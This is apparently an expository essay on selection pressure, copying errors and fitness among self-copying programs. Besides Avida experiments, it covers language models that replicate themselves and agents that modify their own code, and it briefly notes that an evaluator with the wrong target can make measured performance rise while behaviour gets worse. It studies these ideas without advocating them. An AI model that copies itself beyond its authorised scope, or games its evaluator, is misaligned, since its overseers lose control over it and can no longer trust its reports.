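# Selection pressure and fitness functions in populations of self-copying programs and AI agents

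## Self-copying programs and the argument for selection

Natural selection is the process by which some versions of a thing become more common than others because they leave more copies. Charles Darwin described it in plants and animals, but it does not require living matter. It can happen in any population whose members copy themselves or are copied by people or machines, as long as the copies resemble their originals and some versions leave more copies than others. Researchers have run it inside computers since the 1950s, on populations of short programs and even of bare numbers, in a field called artificial life. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will also act on AI systems and make them selfish. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich find this argument unconvincing as it stands.

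Here, a replicator is anything that can be copied, by people, machines or itself, and whose features affect how often it is copied. A variant is a version of a replicator that differs from others in some feature its copies inherit. The argument for selection is that if copying sometimes introduces errors, some of those errors are inherited and change the rate of copying, and there isn't room for every copy, then the variants that copy themselves better will tend to crowd out the rest. Each part of this argument needs some care, but we first need to explain how a program or machine could copy itself at all.

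### How a program can copy itself

There is a plausible argument that a machine could not build a copy of itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. To build machine B, machine A needs a complete description of B and rules for building it, so A should be more complicated than B, and each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. Self-copying seems even harder, because a machine's description of itself would have to include a description of that description, and so on without end.

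The mathematician John von Neumann worked out a way round this in lectures of 1949, printed after his death in von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts. Any machine X has a description, written φ(X), which takes the form of a chain of parts coding ones and zeros, much like a punched tape. The scheme needs three devices. A constructor, A, takes in φ(X) and builds X, using up the tape as it goes. A copier, B, takes in φ(X) and turns it into two copies of φ(X). A control unit, C, switches the other two on and off in this order:

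1. C starts B, which makes two copies of φ(X).
2. C starts A, which builds X from one copy and destroys that copy in the process.
3. C ties X to the copy that remains and cuts the pair loose.

The product is X + φ(X). If X is the combination A + B + C itself, the machine (A + B + C) with the tape φ(A + B + C) produces another machine (A + B + C) with another tape φ(A + B + C), so it reproduces itself. The book's editor notes that if B makes only two copies of the tape, the parent ends up without one, so B has to make three for the parent to keep reproducing. The argument is not circular, because A, B and C are defined for any X, without assuming that X will be A + B + C.

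The regress disappears because the machine uses the tape in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, while the copier duplicates it without interpreting it, so the tape never has to describe itself. The same method works in this English sentence: Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it will write the same sentence, treating the words outside the quotation marks as an instruction and the words inside as text to copy.

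This double use also determines which errors pass to the next generation. Von Neumann considered a machine with an additional device D that plays no part in reproduction, so that the tape reads φ(A + B + C + D), and a random change to a single element. A change to the working machinery of A, B or C will usually stop the machine from reproducing. If the change is in the part of the tape that describes A, B or C, the machine produces a sterile offspring. If it is in the part that describes D, the offspring has a different device, D′, and a tape that describes D′, and all its descendants inherit both. A change to D itself is not inherited, because the offspring is built from the tape.

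His detailed design, on a grid of cells, was far too big for the computers of his time. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, puts a single machine with its tape at about 200,000 cells and dates the first (simplified) implementation to 1995. An ordinary program in a computer's memory can copy itself much more easily. The processor already does the constructor's job, and the list of instructions serves as both machine and tape. The processor executes the list, and a loop within the list reads it as data and writes it line by line into free memory. Programs in Avida, a widely used system for experiments on evolution, copy themselves in this way. A wrong character in the new list is an error in the description, so the next copy will have it too. To test whether a program really copies itself, the International Society for Artificial Life suggests asking whether a mutation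 could stop it from doing so.

### Three conditions for selection

In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) gave the most cited summary of what selection requires. He listed three principles: individuals in a population vary; different variants survive and reproduce at different rates; and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to future generations. He deliberately didn't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so the principles apply to culture as well as genes.

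Collisions between copies can produce variation. Nils Aall Barricelli, who began experiments on the Princeton computer of von Neumann's group in 1953, had first tried his ideas by hand on graph paper. *From Idea to Reality* describes how he drew a strip of squares, each empty or holding a small whole number. At every step, a number n copied itself into the square n places away, to one side if it was positive and to the other if it was negative. When two numbers landed on the same square, the rules put a different number there, which then copied itself by its own value. These numbers had heritable variation and adapted to their surroundings to a degree, but Barricelli was disappointed because they would never become anything but plain numbers. A system can meet Lewontin's conditions for change by selection without ever producing anything elaborate.

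*Evolutionary self-replication as a mechanism for producing artificial intelligence* (Schmidgall and Hays, 2021) gives a clear example of differences in fitness. It describes an experiment on a row of 32 cells, each of which could hold one small neural network. Each network pushed a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it, and the system deleted the network when the pole tipped too far. At each time step, a surviving network had some chance of copying itself into an empty neighbouring cell, so networks that balanced the pole for longer had more chances to copy themselves. The first 200 or so networks lasted about 100 time steps on average. Around the 225th, the average jumped to 1,500. After the 300th, a network appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants soon filled the row.

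The same experiment also has heredity, because each copy had its parent's connection strengths with a little random noise added, so the copy of a good balancer was likely to balance well. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that parent and offspring need only resemble each other more than two individuals picked at random from different generations do. He also corrects Lewontin's claim that fitness must be heritable, since it is enough for the trait to be heritable. Suppose that tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in this generation and that height runs in families, but that height has no effect on reproduction in the next generation. The population still grows taller, even though fitness is not heritable. Lewontin's own later versions of the conditions also require only that the trait be heritable.

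### Fitness, fitness functions and chance

Fitness is the expected number of copies a variant leaves in a given environment. Both "expected" and "given environment" matter in that definition, and so does a stretch of time that it leaves unstated. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that reproduce by splitting in two, type A every day and type B every two days. Each individual leaves exactly two offspring, so a bare count finds no difference between the types. The remedy is to work out the factor λ by which each type multiplies per day, from the equation

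1 = Σ λ^(−x) l(x) m(x),

where l(x) is the chance of reaching age x (in days) and m(x) the number of offspring at that age. For A this gives 1 = 2/λ, so λ = 2. For B it gives 1 = 2/λ², so λ is the square root of 2, about 1.41. After ten days a single A has become 1,024 and a single B has become 32. A program that gets through its copying loop in half the time has just this kind of advantage.

Whether a mutation helps can depend on the environment. Lewontin reports test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues supplied strands of RNA with a copying enzyme and raw materials. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutants, including one that resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. At those rates, a mixture that started with equal numbers of each would have about 1,400 mutants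 for every original after 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutation gave no advantage.

A fitness function is the rule that assigns every possible variant a fitness, a number for its chance of leaving copies, based on its features or behaviour. A designer writes an imposed fitness function and applies it from outside. Schmidgall and Hays describe the usual routine: generate a random population, score each member against an objective, select by score, vary the survivors to make a new population, and repeat. The International Society for Artificial Life compares this to breeding dogs for the colour of their fur. Implicit fitness follows from how well a variant copies itself in its environment, without anyone setting it. The pole-balancing networks had implicit fitness, although designers may still greatly influence it. Schmidgall and Hays did not score the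 networks or allot them offspring, but they did decide that a network would be deleted if its pole fell.

Selection pressure is the strength with which differences in a trait go together with differences in fitness. Without it, a population can still change by drift, which is change in the make-up of a finite population due to chance alone. If two programs differ only in an instruction that never runs, and a disk failure happens to wipe out most copies of one, the other becomes more common through drift. If the idle instruction is in a program that also has a faster copying loop, the instruction will spread, but only because it is copied along with the loop. Godfrey-Smith handles both cases by requiring that a trait evolves by natural selection only if differences in that trait are part of the cause of the differences in reproduction.

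The philosopher Samir Okasha has proposed a more quantitative way to separate selection from drift. He splits an individual's actual number of offspring into the expected number and a deviation from it, then attributes the expected number to selection and the deviation to drift. Godfrey-Smith's objection seems right, however. A result can match the expected value by luck, so identifying what produced it requires knowing the causes, not just the size of the deviation.

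### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms in hand the argument for selection among self-copying programs runs as follows.

1. Programs copy themselves, and the copying sometimes makes errors.
2. Some errors change how often the program that carries them copies itself, and these errors pass to its copies.
3. Memory, processor time and other resources allow fewer copies to persist than the programs make.
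4. Therefore the variants that copy themselves better tend to replace the others.

The premises about errors cover Lewontin's three conditions for selection: variation, differential fitness and heredity. The premise about resources goes beyond them. Lewontin held that scarcity is "not integral to the argument", although Darwin came to his theory through Malthus's writing on overpopulation. Lewontin gave the example of two bacterial strains that divide at different speeds in more broth than they can use. The faster strain makes up a growing share of the total even though neither takes anything from the other.

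He is right that better copiers gain share even when resources are unlimited, but this doesn't mean they replace the others. In the example of types A and B, starting from one of each in unlimited memory, A makes up 97 per cent of the population after ten days, yet the number of Bs is still growing. If the store has room for only a thousand programs and the shares change as before, B falls to about thirty copies by the tenth day and about one by the twentieth, when a small accident could eliminate it. So the premise about resources is needed for the conclusion as stated, but not for the weaker conclusion that better copiers become relatively more common.

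Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion does not strictly follow. Godfrey-Smith gives a numerical example, adapted from the philosopher Robert Brandon, of a population that has variation, heredity and differences in fitness but does not change. It has twelve individuals, four at each of three levels of a trait. Two of the top four leave two offspring each, two of the bottom four leave none, and everyone else leaves one, so individuals with higher levels of the trait are fitter on average. But the offspring of the other two at the top are born at the middle level, and the offspring of two in the middle are born at the bottom. The new generation therefore also has four individuals at each level, because biased inheritance lowers the average by as much as selection raises it. A population can also stay the same when the intermediate form is fittest but its offspring vary in both directions.

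Godfrey-Smith's repaired version, for a population in which the generations do not overlap, requires that the trait varies, that it covaries with the number of offspring partly because it affects that number, and that offspring inherit it without a bias in one direction. The third requirement matters for programs because random changes to a working program damage it far more often than they improve it (von Neumann expected most random mutations in his machine to be lethal), so inheritance is biased toward worse programs. Whether selection can overcome this bias depends on the error rate. Above a certain rate, called the error threshold, selection can no longer keep a favoured variant in the population.

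### Whether "the fittest survive" is a tautology

An old objection to the argument for selection is that it is a tautology. If the fittest are defined as those that leave the most offspring, Herbert Spencer's slogan "survival of the fittest" means only that those that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* notes that biologists have often invited this objection by defining fitness this way, and quotes C. H. Waddington doing so in 1968.

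The usual reply treats fitness as a disposition, like fragility. A fragile glass may never break, but if it does, its fragility helps explain why. Similarly, an organism or program can have a high expected number of offspring but leave none through bad luck. The expected number is the average of the possible numbers of offspring, weighted by their probabilities. *Two Faces of Fitness* (Sober, 2001) gives the example of an organism with a probability of 0.5 of leaving no offspring, 0.25 of leaving one, 0.125 of leaving two and 0.125 of leaving three. Its expected number is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.875, although the most likely outcome is that it leaves none.

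If fitness is the expected number of copies rather than the observed number, the fitter variant may not leave more copies, and in small populations it often won't. With programs, the two numbers can be measured separately. An experimenter can start the same variant a thousand times from the same state and average the number of copies it leaves. The experimenter can then use that average to predict what happens when the variant competes with a rival in a new run, though the prediction may be wrong.

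The general principle that variants with a higher expected number of copies tend to become more common is close to a piece of probability theory. The empirical content is mostly in the premises: whether copying in a given population makes heritable errors, which features raise the expected number of copies there, and by how much.

There is also a live dispute over whether the plain expected number is the right quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Brandon in which one type has two offspring every year while another alternates between one and three. Both average two. Over ten years, however, the steady type multiplies by 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024, and the alternating type by 3 to the fifth, or 243. (The encyclopedia prints 512 for the steady type, which is only nine doublings.) Brandon's response was to subtract from the expected number some function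 of the variance, a function that nobody can write down before examining the case. Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey proposed in 2013 to define fitness by long-run growth instead:

F = exp( lim (1/t) ∫ Pr(ω) ln φ(ω, t) dω ), as t goes to infinity,

where ω ranges over the possible lines of descent from an individual, Pr(ω) is the probability of each, and φ(ω, t) is now the number of descendants in that line at time t. For the steady type F is 2, and for the alternating type it is the square root of 3, about 1.73, which ranks them correctly. The definition has limits of its own, since F is zero for any lineage that is certain to die out in the end. In a steady environment the expected number of copies per unit of time is usually good enough, and the long-run measure matters most where good and bad times alternate.

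### Some hard cases

A forest fire does not select for fast flames, even though some flames spread faster than others and the fuel is limited, because flames lack heredity. How hot a new flame burns depends on the wood and wind where it burns, and hardly at all on the flame that lit it. Arthur Burks, the editor of von Neumann's lectures, described a simpler case in a 1970 passage quoted in *von Neumann and Complexity*. In his example, a cell in a grid switches on whenever one of its neighbours is on, so each lit cell trivially "reproduces" in the cells around it. Burks concluded that a self-reproducing machine should have some minimum of complexity. Selection fails here for a more specific reason, which is that there is only one way for a cell to be on, so nothing varies.

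Von Neumann was worried by growing crystals, which reproduce themselves by any naive definition, though nobody wants to count them as self-reproducing. He proposed that self-reproduction should include the ability to undergo inheritable mutations. This seems a better test than complexity because we can look for evidence of whether something passes it. Even a simple crystal would meet Lewontin's conditions if it passed its defects on to the crystals that grow from it and those defects affected the speed of growth.

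Another case is a product line that engineers improve from year to year. Models differ, some sell better, and next year's model resembles this year's best seller. Boudry and Friederich accept that such a process can meet the minimal conditions for selection, but they regard it as a marginal case because engineers foresee the effects of their changes, make large leaps and borrow freely from rival lines. Godfrey-Smith's definition is more permissive. It doesn't require variation to be random, and he sees no theoretical importance for biology in the distinction between natural and artificial selection, though he grants that selection may explain less when the variation is already directed. The two positions are compatible, and the practical question is how much of the improvement comes from selection and how much from the engineers' directed changes. Selection contributes when a firm launches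 ten versions and keeps the two that sell, but the product can also improve without selection among versions, as when engineers find a fault and correct it in every version at once.

A computer virus that copies itself perfectly has the heredity that the fire lacks, but its copies don't vary. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases because they reproduce at different rates but have no mutation or recombination to produce variation. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) uses "self-replication" for making identical copies and "self-reproduction" for copying that allows variation. Selection can still occur among perfect copiers for a while. If two strains are released at once, the one that spreads faster may drive out the other, and all of Lewontin's conditions are met while both exist. Once only one strain remains, selection can't resume until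 a programmer writes a new one or a copying error occurs.

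## Copying errors as the source of variation

The argument's first premise is that programs copy themselves, sometimes with errors. Selection can begin without errors, as with the two strains of perfectly copying computer virus, but it eliminates the initial differences between programs. Suppose a store with room for a thousand programs starts with a hundred copies each of ten error-free variants. If the fastest gains ten per cent on the next fastest in every round of copying, it outnumbers the runner-up by more than a thousand to one after 73 rounds, so the store probably holds nothing else. The population is then no faster than the best program it started with.

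For evolution to continue, new differences that can be passed on must keep appearing. Crother and Murray (2019), in *Early usage and meaning of evolvability*, quote the geneticist Hermann Muller, who in 1963 required mutations "that are themselves replicable", and Hanson, a biologist of the same decade, who required that at least some of the variants keep the ability to reproduce. An error that stops a program from copying itself adds no variation that later copies can inherit, however often it occurs.

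### Where new variants come from

The simplest copying error is a substitution, which replaces one instruction with another. In Avida, the experimenter sets the probability of a substitution for each instruction. *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* (2016) also describes insertions and deletions of single instructions, which occur at their own rates when the new copy separates from the old. These matter because substitutions alone cannot change a program's length. Sometimes a program also copies a whole sequence of instructions twice.

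Other errors come from the program's own instructions. LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2015), in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, searched a billion random Avida programs of fifteen instructions each and found 75 that could reproduce. With random errors switched off, 22 made exact copies. The other 53 still miscopied themselves because their code skipped a position or wrote an instruction in the wrong one. Their offspring could still reproduce, and these lineages eventually gave rise to exact copiers. The rate of such errors depends on how the program is written and isn't set by the experimenter.

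Recombination joins part of one program to part of another. It can produce many new variants without any copying errors. If the programs in a population differ at ten places, with two versions at each, 1,024 combinations are possible. But recombination only rearranges existing differences. Once selection has left one version at every place, recombining two programs produces the same program again.

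Finally, a person or another program can edit the instructions on purpose. Copies inherit edits just as they inherit copying errors, so selection can act on both. Edits differ from copying errors because they can change many places at once and usually have an aim, whereas most random changes that have any effect are harmful.

### How much error selection can withstand

Because most errors do harm, a population can have too many of them. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in 1971, and the simplest case takes only a few lines. One favoured variant, a program of L symbols, makes s copies in the time that each of its rivals makes one. The copying gets each symbol wrong with probability u, independently of the others, so a whole copy is exact with probability (1 − u)^L. For every copy that a rival makes, the favoured variant therefore makes s(1 − u)^L exact copies of itself. Its miscopied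 offspring join the rivals. It persists only if

s(1 − u)^L > 1.

The same reasoning gives the share of the population that the favoured variant ends up with. If its share is now x, its share in the next round is s(1 − u)^L x divided by sx + (1 − x), which counts all the copies made. The share stops changing when that divisor equals s(1 − u)^L, which happens at

x = (s(1 − u)^L − 1) / (s − 1).

For a program of 100 symbols that copies itself twice as fast as its rivals, the condition becomes (1 − u)^100 > 1/2, so the error rate per symbol, u, must stay below an error threshold of 1 − 2^(−1/100), or about 0.0069. At an error rate of 0.001, the favoured variant settles at 81 per cent of the population, and at 0.005 it settles at 21 per cent. At 0.007 it disappears, even though it still copies itself twice as fast as its rivals.

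*Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* notes that Eigen presented the threshold as a limit on how much information a genome can hold. Solving the condition for length gives a maximum of roughly ln(s)/u symbols. With an error rate of 0.001, a program with a twofold speed advantage can maintain about 690 symbols, and one with a thousandfold advantage can maintain only ten times as many. Halving the error rate doubles the maximum length, so long programs benefit far more from accuracy than from speed. *Monomer abundance distribution patterns as a universal biosignature* (2011) reports a matching result from Avida. At a nearly lethal error rate of 0.08 per instruction, the programs lost the ability to do the calculations that would have given them extra processor time, and shrank to very short sequences that were more likely to be copied without errors.

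The formula assumes a single favoured variant whose rivals are all equally fit, and it ignores back mutation, the rare error that restores the favoured variant. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) shows that with any back mutation there is strictly no threshold, because errors keep recreating the favoured variant. If back mutation is very rare, however, the population behaves almost as if there were no back mutation. In a finite population the threshold is also less sharp, and chance can eliminate the favoured variant even when the error rate is below the threshold. The assumption about rivals seems more serious to me than ignoring back mutation or finite population size, since real mutants range from harmless to lethal, and lethal mutants don't survive to compete with the favoured variant.

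Bull and colleagues relax that last assumption by giving the rival an error rate of its own. In one of their examples, the first of two variants leaves three offspring and the second leaves two, but errors spoil twice as large a fraction of the first variant's offspring. If μ is the fraction that the second loses, the two leave equal numbers of true copies when 3(1 − 2μ) = 2(1 − μ), or μ = 1/4. Above that rate the second variant takes over, although the first could have survived on its own until μ reached 1/3. The second survives until μ reaches 1/2. So crossing an error threshold is different from extinction, because the population survives as a slower program that errors harm less.

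### Slower programs that beat faster ones

A miscopied program may work as well as the original, so success in a competition depends on how many copies work, not how many are exact. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, write a strain's growth rate as σQ, where σ is its copying speed and Q is the share of its offspring that are viable. If copies have μ errors on average, and a fraction α of errors are lethal while the rest have no effect, then Q = e^(−αμ). In their example, strain A copies itself 1.1 times as fast as strain B, but its α is 0.4 and B's is 0.2. Strain A therefore grows faster when μ is below ln(1.1)/0.2, or about 0.48, and strain B grows faster when μ is above that value.

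In 2001 Wilke, Adami and three colleagues tested the idea on digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves inside a simulated computer and compete for its memory and processor time. They took 40 different ancestors and founded two populations from each. Each pair of populations evolved for 1,000 generations in the same environment, but one had four times the error rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-error population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then made the two dominant programs from each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of error rates.

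In all 12 pairs, the faster program won at low error rates, but the slower program drove it to extinction at high ones. In two pairs, the faster program was more than ten times as fast. Under the simple formula, overcoming a tenfold difference in speed takes at least ln(10), or 2.3, errors per copy, because the two values of α can differ by at most one. The average fitness of each strain, measured at each error rate, predicted where the outcome would switch. In one pair, the switch came at an error rate of about 1.25. Caltech, where Wilke worked, called the result "survival of the flattest" in its announcement, because the fast program can be pictured on a high, narrow peak of fitness and the slow one on a low, broad peak.

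This is strong evidence that the effect is real in digital organisms, particularly since the researchers chose the pairs in which the slower program was at the greatest disadvantage. It is less clear how far the effect extends. Wilke and Adami say they don't understand well what makes a digital organism tolerant of errors, though redundancy and the loss of highly optimised functions seem to play a part. By 2003, virologists had not clearly shown a slower virus displacing a faster one because it tolerated errors better.

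### Whether copying has to make errors

Experimenters deliberately introduce copying errors into Avida. Ordinary computers copy files very accurately. If copying a file of 10^12 bits (125 gigabytes) gets one bit in 10^15 wrong, the expected number of errors per copy is 10^12 × 10^−15 = 0.001, so about one copy in a thousand contains an error. This is far below the error threshold, since a variant would need to copy itself only 0.1 per cent faster than its rivals to persist. A million copies would still include about a thousand with errors, which leaves some variation for selection to act on.

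A checksum eliminates nearly all copying errors. It is a short number computed from the whole file, and a damaged file will almost certainly give a different number. The copying program computes the checksum of both the original and the copy, and if they differ, it discards the copy and tries again. With a 64-bit checksum, a damaged copy matches by luck about once in 2^64 cases, a probability of about 5 × 10^−20. Since about one copy in a thousand is damaged, the chance that a copy is both damaged and accepted is about 5 × 10^−23. The expected number of undetected errors in a trillion copies is therefore far less than one. The program has to make about one extra copy per thousand and take the time to compute the checksums.

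Some changes can get past the check. If the original was damaged in storage before anyone computed its checksum, the copies will reproduce the damage. Anyone who deliberately edits a program can also compute a new checksum for the edited version. An error that disabled the checking code would let later errors accumulate, but it would have to occur after the copy had passed its parent's check, because that check would catch it.

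Physical copying can never be perfect, but it can easily be accurate enough that no errors occur in practice. This is also true for AI models, whose weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, are stored in a file. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, concludes that a model that replicates by copying this file does not evolve, because the copies do not vary. An engineer might determine how accurately a program copies itself, and therefore whether it makes errors, but selection might also do so if accuracy is heritable.

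### Selection on copying accuracy

Suppose two programs copy themselves equally fast, but one is more accurate. The more accurate one leaves more working copies right away, because fewer of its offspring are damaged. The less accurate one is more likely to produce an improvement, but its lineage may die out before a useful error occurs.

Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, measured how mutation rates affect adaptation in Avida. They first ran populations for about 15,000 generations at each of 15 fixed rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per program per generation, with 50 runs at each rate. The populations at about 4.6 mutations ended up fittest. If errors fall independently, only about one copy in a hundred escapes mutation at that rate, so by Eigen's formula a favoured program would need to copy itself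 about a hundred times as fast as its rivals to persist. The result suggests that Avida is far from the simple case in which one favoured variant competes against rivals that are all equally fit.

They then made the error rate itself heritable and let it evolve. It ended far below the best rate, whether it started above or below it. In the populations that started at 10 mutations, selection lowered the rate past the optimum. The average logarithm of final fitness was 4.6 in these populations and 1.2 in those that started at 0.001, compared with 14.5 at the best fixed rate. When programs with the best long-term rate competed directly against otherwise identical programs that made no errors, the exact copiers drove the others extinct in all 50 runs, in fewer than 40 generations.

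Clune and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the fitness landscape. If a program can improve through small steps that are each an advantage, useful errors are common and quickly raise its fitness. If it must pass through worse versions to reach a better one, the improvement may take a long time to appear, while errors lower the lineage's fitness in every generation. The researchers tested this explanation on simplified landscapes. Populations evolved close to the best error rate where there was no valley of worse versions, or only a narrow one. As the valley widened, the evolved rate fell to a small fraction of the best rate.

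A further test removed the delay in crossing the valley. In a landscape with a fairly wide valley, programs with the best long-term error rate (0.24 there) competed against more accurate ones with a rate of 0.06. When all of them started on the near side, the best-rate programs took over in 149 of 250 runs and the more accurate ones in 24, with the rest undecided after 300 generations. When a single best-rate program started on the far side, its kind took over in 242 runs and the more accurate kind in none. This is fairly convincing evidence that the delay is what favours accuracy.

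### Language models that make their own errors

Experiments in a November 2026 manuscript by Hintze make it possible to ask the same question about language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next. In the main design, a string of code called the genome is used in two ways, like von Neumann's tape. A sandbox runs the string as a program, which builds a small new language model and trains it to memorise that same string. The sandbox then prompts the new model, which writes out the string one byte at a time, choosing each byte at random according to the probabilities it has learned. When it chooses an unlikely byte, the offspring's genome contains an error. A model that has memorised the string well makes fewer errors.

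The first genome was 1,791 bytes long. Hintze prompted an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, to write it and the other genomes described here. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every error was fatal, since almost any change breaks a program written in ordinary code. A longer version also had 1,027 bytes of comments, which the model copies but the computer never runs. An error changed "ever" to "evs." in one of the comments. All 20 of the mutant's offspring carried the error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them. So an error is heritable if it doesn't break the program.

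To test whether selection could improve a replicator, Hintze started from a deliberately poor one. It had 48 short lines that set the model's size and training, and errors could damage these lines without breaking the program. Only 5.5 per cent of its copies were exact, so its 24 offspring included about 1.3 exact copies, barely enough to replace it. In a population of 100 with equal computing budgets, only 7 to 12 members were viable in the first few generations. By the 16th generation, 92 per cent of copies were exact. The improvement came from two copying errors, one that widened the model's network and one that raised its learning rate. This was a single population, but it shows that selection acting on copying errors can make such errors rarer.

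A fitness function has to count working copies, or it will predict the wrong winner. In an earlier run, the sandbox ignored whether copies worked and chose parents in proportion to how quickly they built their models. A mutant that hardly trained its model at all filled 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population died out in generation 18.

Hintze also tried a design in which models copied their weights directly. The weights produced a line of code that changed a few weights at random in each copy. The models were scored on a game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, and 100 populations evolved at each of four mutation rates. The starting model got half the trials right, and the populations improved to an average of only 57 to 60 per cent. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as damage accumulated.

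Twelve populations at that rate instead stopped evolving. In each, a mutation had independently commented out the part of the line that changes the weights, so the computer skipped it and every copy was exact. These exact copiers took over because none of their offspring were damaged. Giving exact copies a fitness of zero didn't help, since all 80 populations that Hintze ran under this rule died out.

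Evolution went much better when errors fell mainly in the code that controlled behavior. In the design that used a string of code as the genome, Hintze gave one lineage a mechanism that mainly varied the 64 letters controlling play in the block game and left the copying code largely alone. That lineage reached a perfect score in 107 steps. An overall error rate is little use for predicting whether a population can adapt unless one also knows which parts of the program the errors affect.

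These models were tiny, with between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters. In a trial with a real language model of 600 million parameters, the offspring was trained on text that its parent generated. It learned to copy the genome almost exactly but recovered only about a third of the parent's margin over chance on standard tests. Copying the model's file takes much less computation and loses nothing, so large models seem unlikely to evolve through accidental errors unless someone designs them to make errors.

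### Variation with a direction

Variation need not be accidental, however. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a draft dated 20 November, compares selection among fixed behaviours with two processes that create new ones. In its mathematical model, each individual chooses between two actions, and all individuals face the same environment, which is in one of two states. Only those whose action suits the state reproduce. A lineage that always chose the same action would eventually die out, and the lineage that grows fastest in the long run divides its members between the actions in proportion to how often each one succeeds.

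Suppose the first action used to succeed half the time, so most individuals choose it with probability 0.5, and then the environment changes so that it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Under what Lo and Zhao call Darwinian evolution, behaviours are fixed, and the population adapts only as individuals who already choose the first action with probability 0.8 become more common. Their advantage in growth per generation is

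Δ = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.193.

If individuals with the new behaviour start as a small fraction q of the population, adaptation takes roughly ln(1/q)/Δ generations. That is about 36 generations if one individual in a thousand starts with it and 72 if one in a million does. If no individual has it, the population never adapts, because the model contains no mutation.

Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn during their lives and pass on what they have learned, so each generation closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour. Agent-directed evolution adds a search before the learning, in which an agent generates several variants of its behaviour, each closing a random part of the gap, and an outside evaluator picks the best variant. Both processes work even if no individual starts with the best behaviour. Lo and Zhao cite the Darwin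 Gödel Machine as an example of this kind of search. It consists of AI agents that modify their own code, test the results and keep the changes that succeed.

Lo and Zhao measure progress by how much growth the population still loses through imperfect behaviour. In the example above, selection alone eventually multiplies this loss by about 0.68 each generation. Learning multiplies it by (1 − λ)², or 0.49 if λ is 0.3. Adding a search over four variants, any of which might close almost the whole gap, brings the typical factor below 0.01. But weak learning can be worse than none in the long run. If λ is 0.1, the factor is 0.81, because learning makes the two groups more alike and reduces the advantage that selection acts on. The ranking of the three processes holds only when learning is effective enough.

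These speeds depend on the assumption that learning and search always move toward the right behaviour, which random error can't do. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target, in which case generating more variants only takes the agents to the wrong behaviour faster, while their measured performance keeps improving. Selection on actual reproduction can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly. None of this has been tested in real populations of agents, but the model shows that a population can adapt without copying errors if it has another source of heritable change.

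The error threshold also applies differently to directed changes, because Eigen's formula treats every altered copy as a loss to the favoured variant, whereas an edit that improves a program on average adds to its success. The premise should therefore be that programs copy themselves and that new heritable differences keep arising among the copies, by accident or design, without damaging so many copies that favoured variants can't persist. This is a claim about particular populations, and it can stop being true of one if selection makes copying exact.

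## Limited resources, competition and chance

The remaining premise is that programs make more copies than memory, processor time and other resources can sustain. The earlier example, in which one program copies itself twice as often as its rival, showed that better copiers gain share even without scarcity. The effect of scarcity is easier to see when the better copier has a much smaller advantage and starts with a tiny share.

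### A small advantage with and without scarcity

Suppose that one variant doubles in number every 10 hours and a new variant doubles every 9, and that the new one starts as one program in a million. After t hours the slower variant has multiplied by 2^(t/10) and the faster by 2^(t/9), so the ratio of faster to slower has multiplied by

2^(t/9 − t/10) = 2^(t/90).

The ratio of the faster variant to the slower one doubles every 90 hours. It has to grow a millionfold before the two are equally common, which takes 90 × log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 1,794 hours, or about 75 days. This calculation does not assume any limit on memory. The faster variant stays rare for most of this time, making up only 6 per cent of the population after 60 days, but it reaches 94 per cent after 90 days.

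No real population could double so many times without losing copies. If the slower variant started with a million programs, there would be about 10^60 of them by the 75th day, far more than the roughly 10^50 atoms in the Earth. But if a machine makes room by deleting programs at random, both variants lose the same fraction, so the ratio still doubles every 90 hours and the two still reach equal numbers after 75 days.

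As in the earlier example, limited space changes what happens to the slower variant. If space were unlimited, its numbers would keep growing. In a store with room for a million programs, they fall to 500,000 by the 75th day and to about one by the 150th, when the variant is close to extinction.

Scarcity is also different from competition. Lewontin recalls Darwin's remark that a plant at the edge of a desert struggles against drought, as it would even if no other plant grew nearby. Likewise, if each copy of a program runs on its own machine with little memory, a variant that needs less memory will crash less often and leave more copies, even though no program takes memory from another. Lewontin mentions Williams's axiomatic version of the theory, which adds a Malthusian limit on population size to make the theory more complete. It seems right to treat the limit as an addition that yields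 a stronger conclusion.

### The replicator equation

The same reasoning works for any number of variants. Let n_i be the number of programs of variant i, and let f_i be its fitness, here the rate at which each of its programs makes copies. With unlimited room,

dn_i/dt = f_i n_i.

Now suppose the store is full and each new copy overwrites a random program. Every program then faces the same rate of deletion, φ, so that

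dn_i/dt = f_i n_i − φ n_i.

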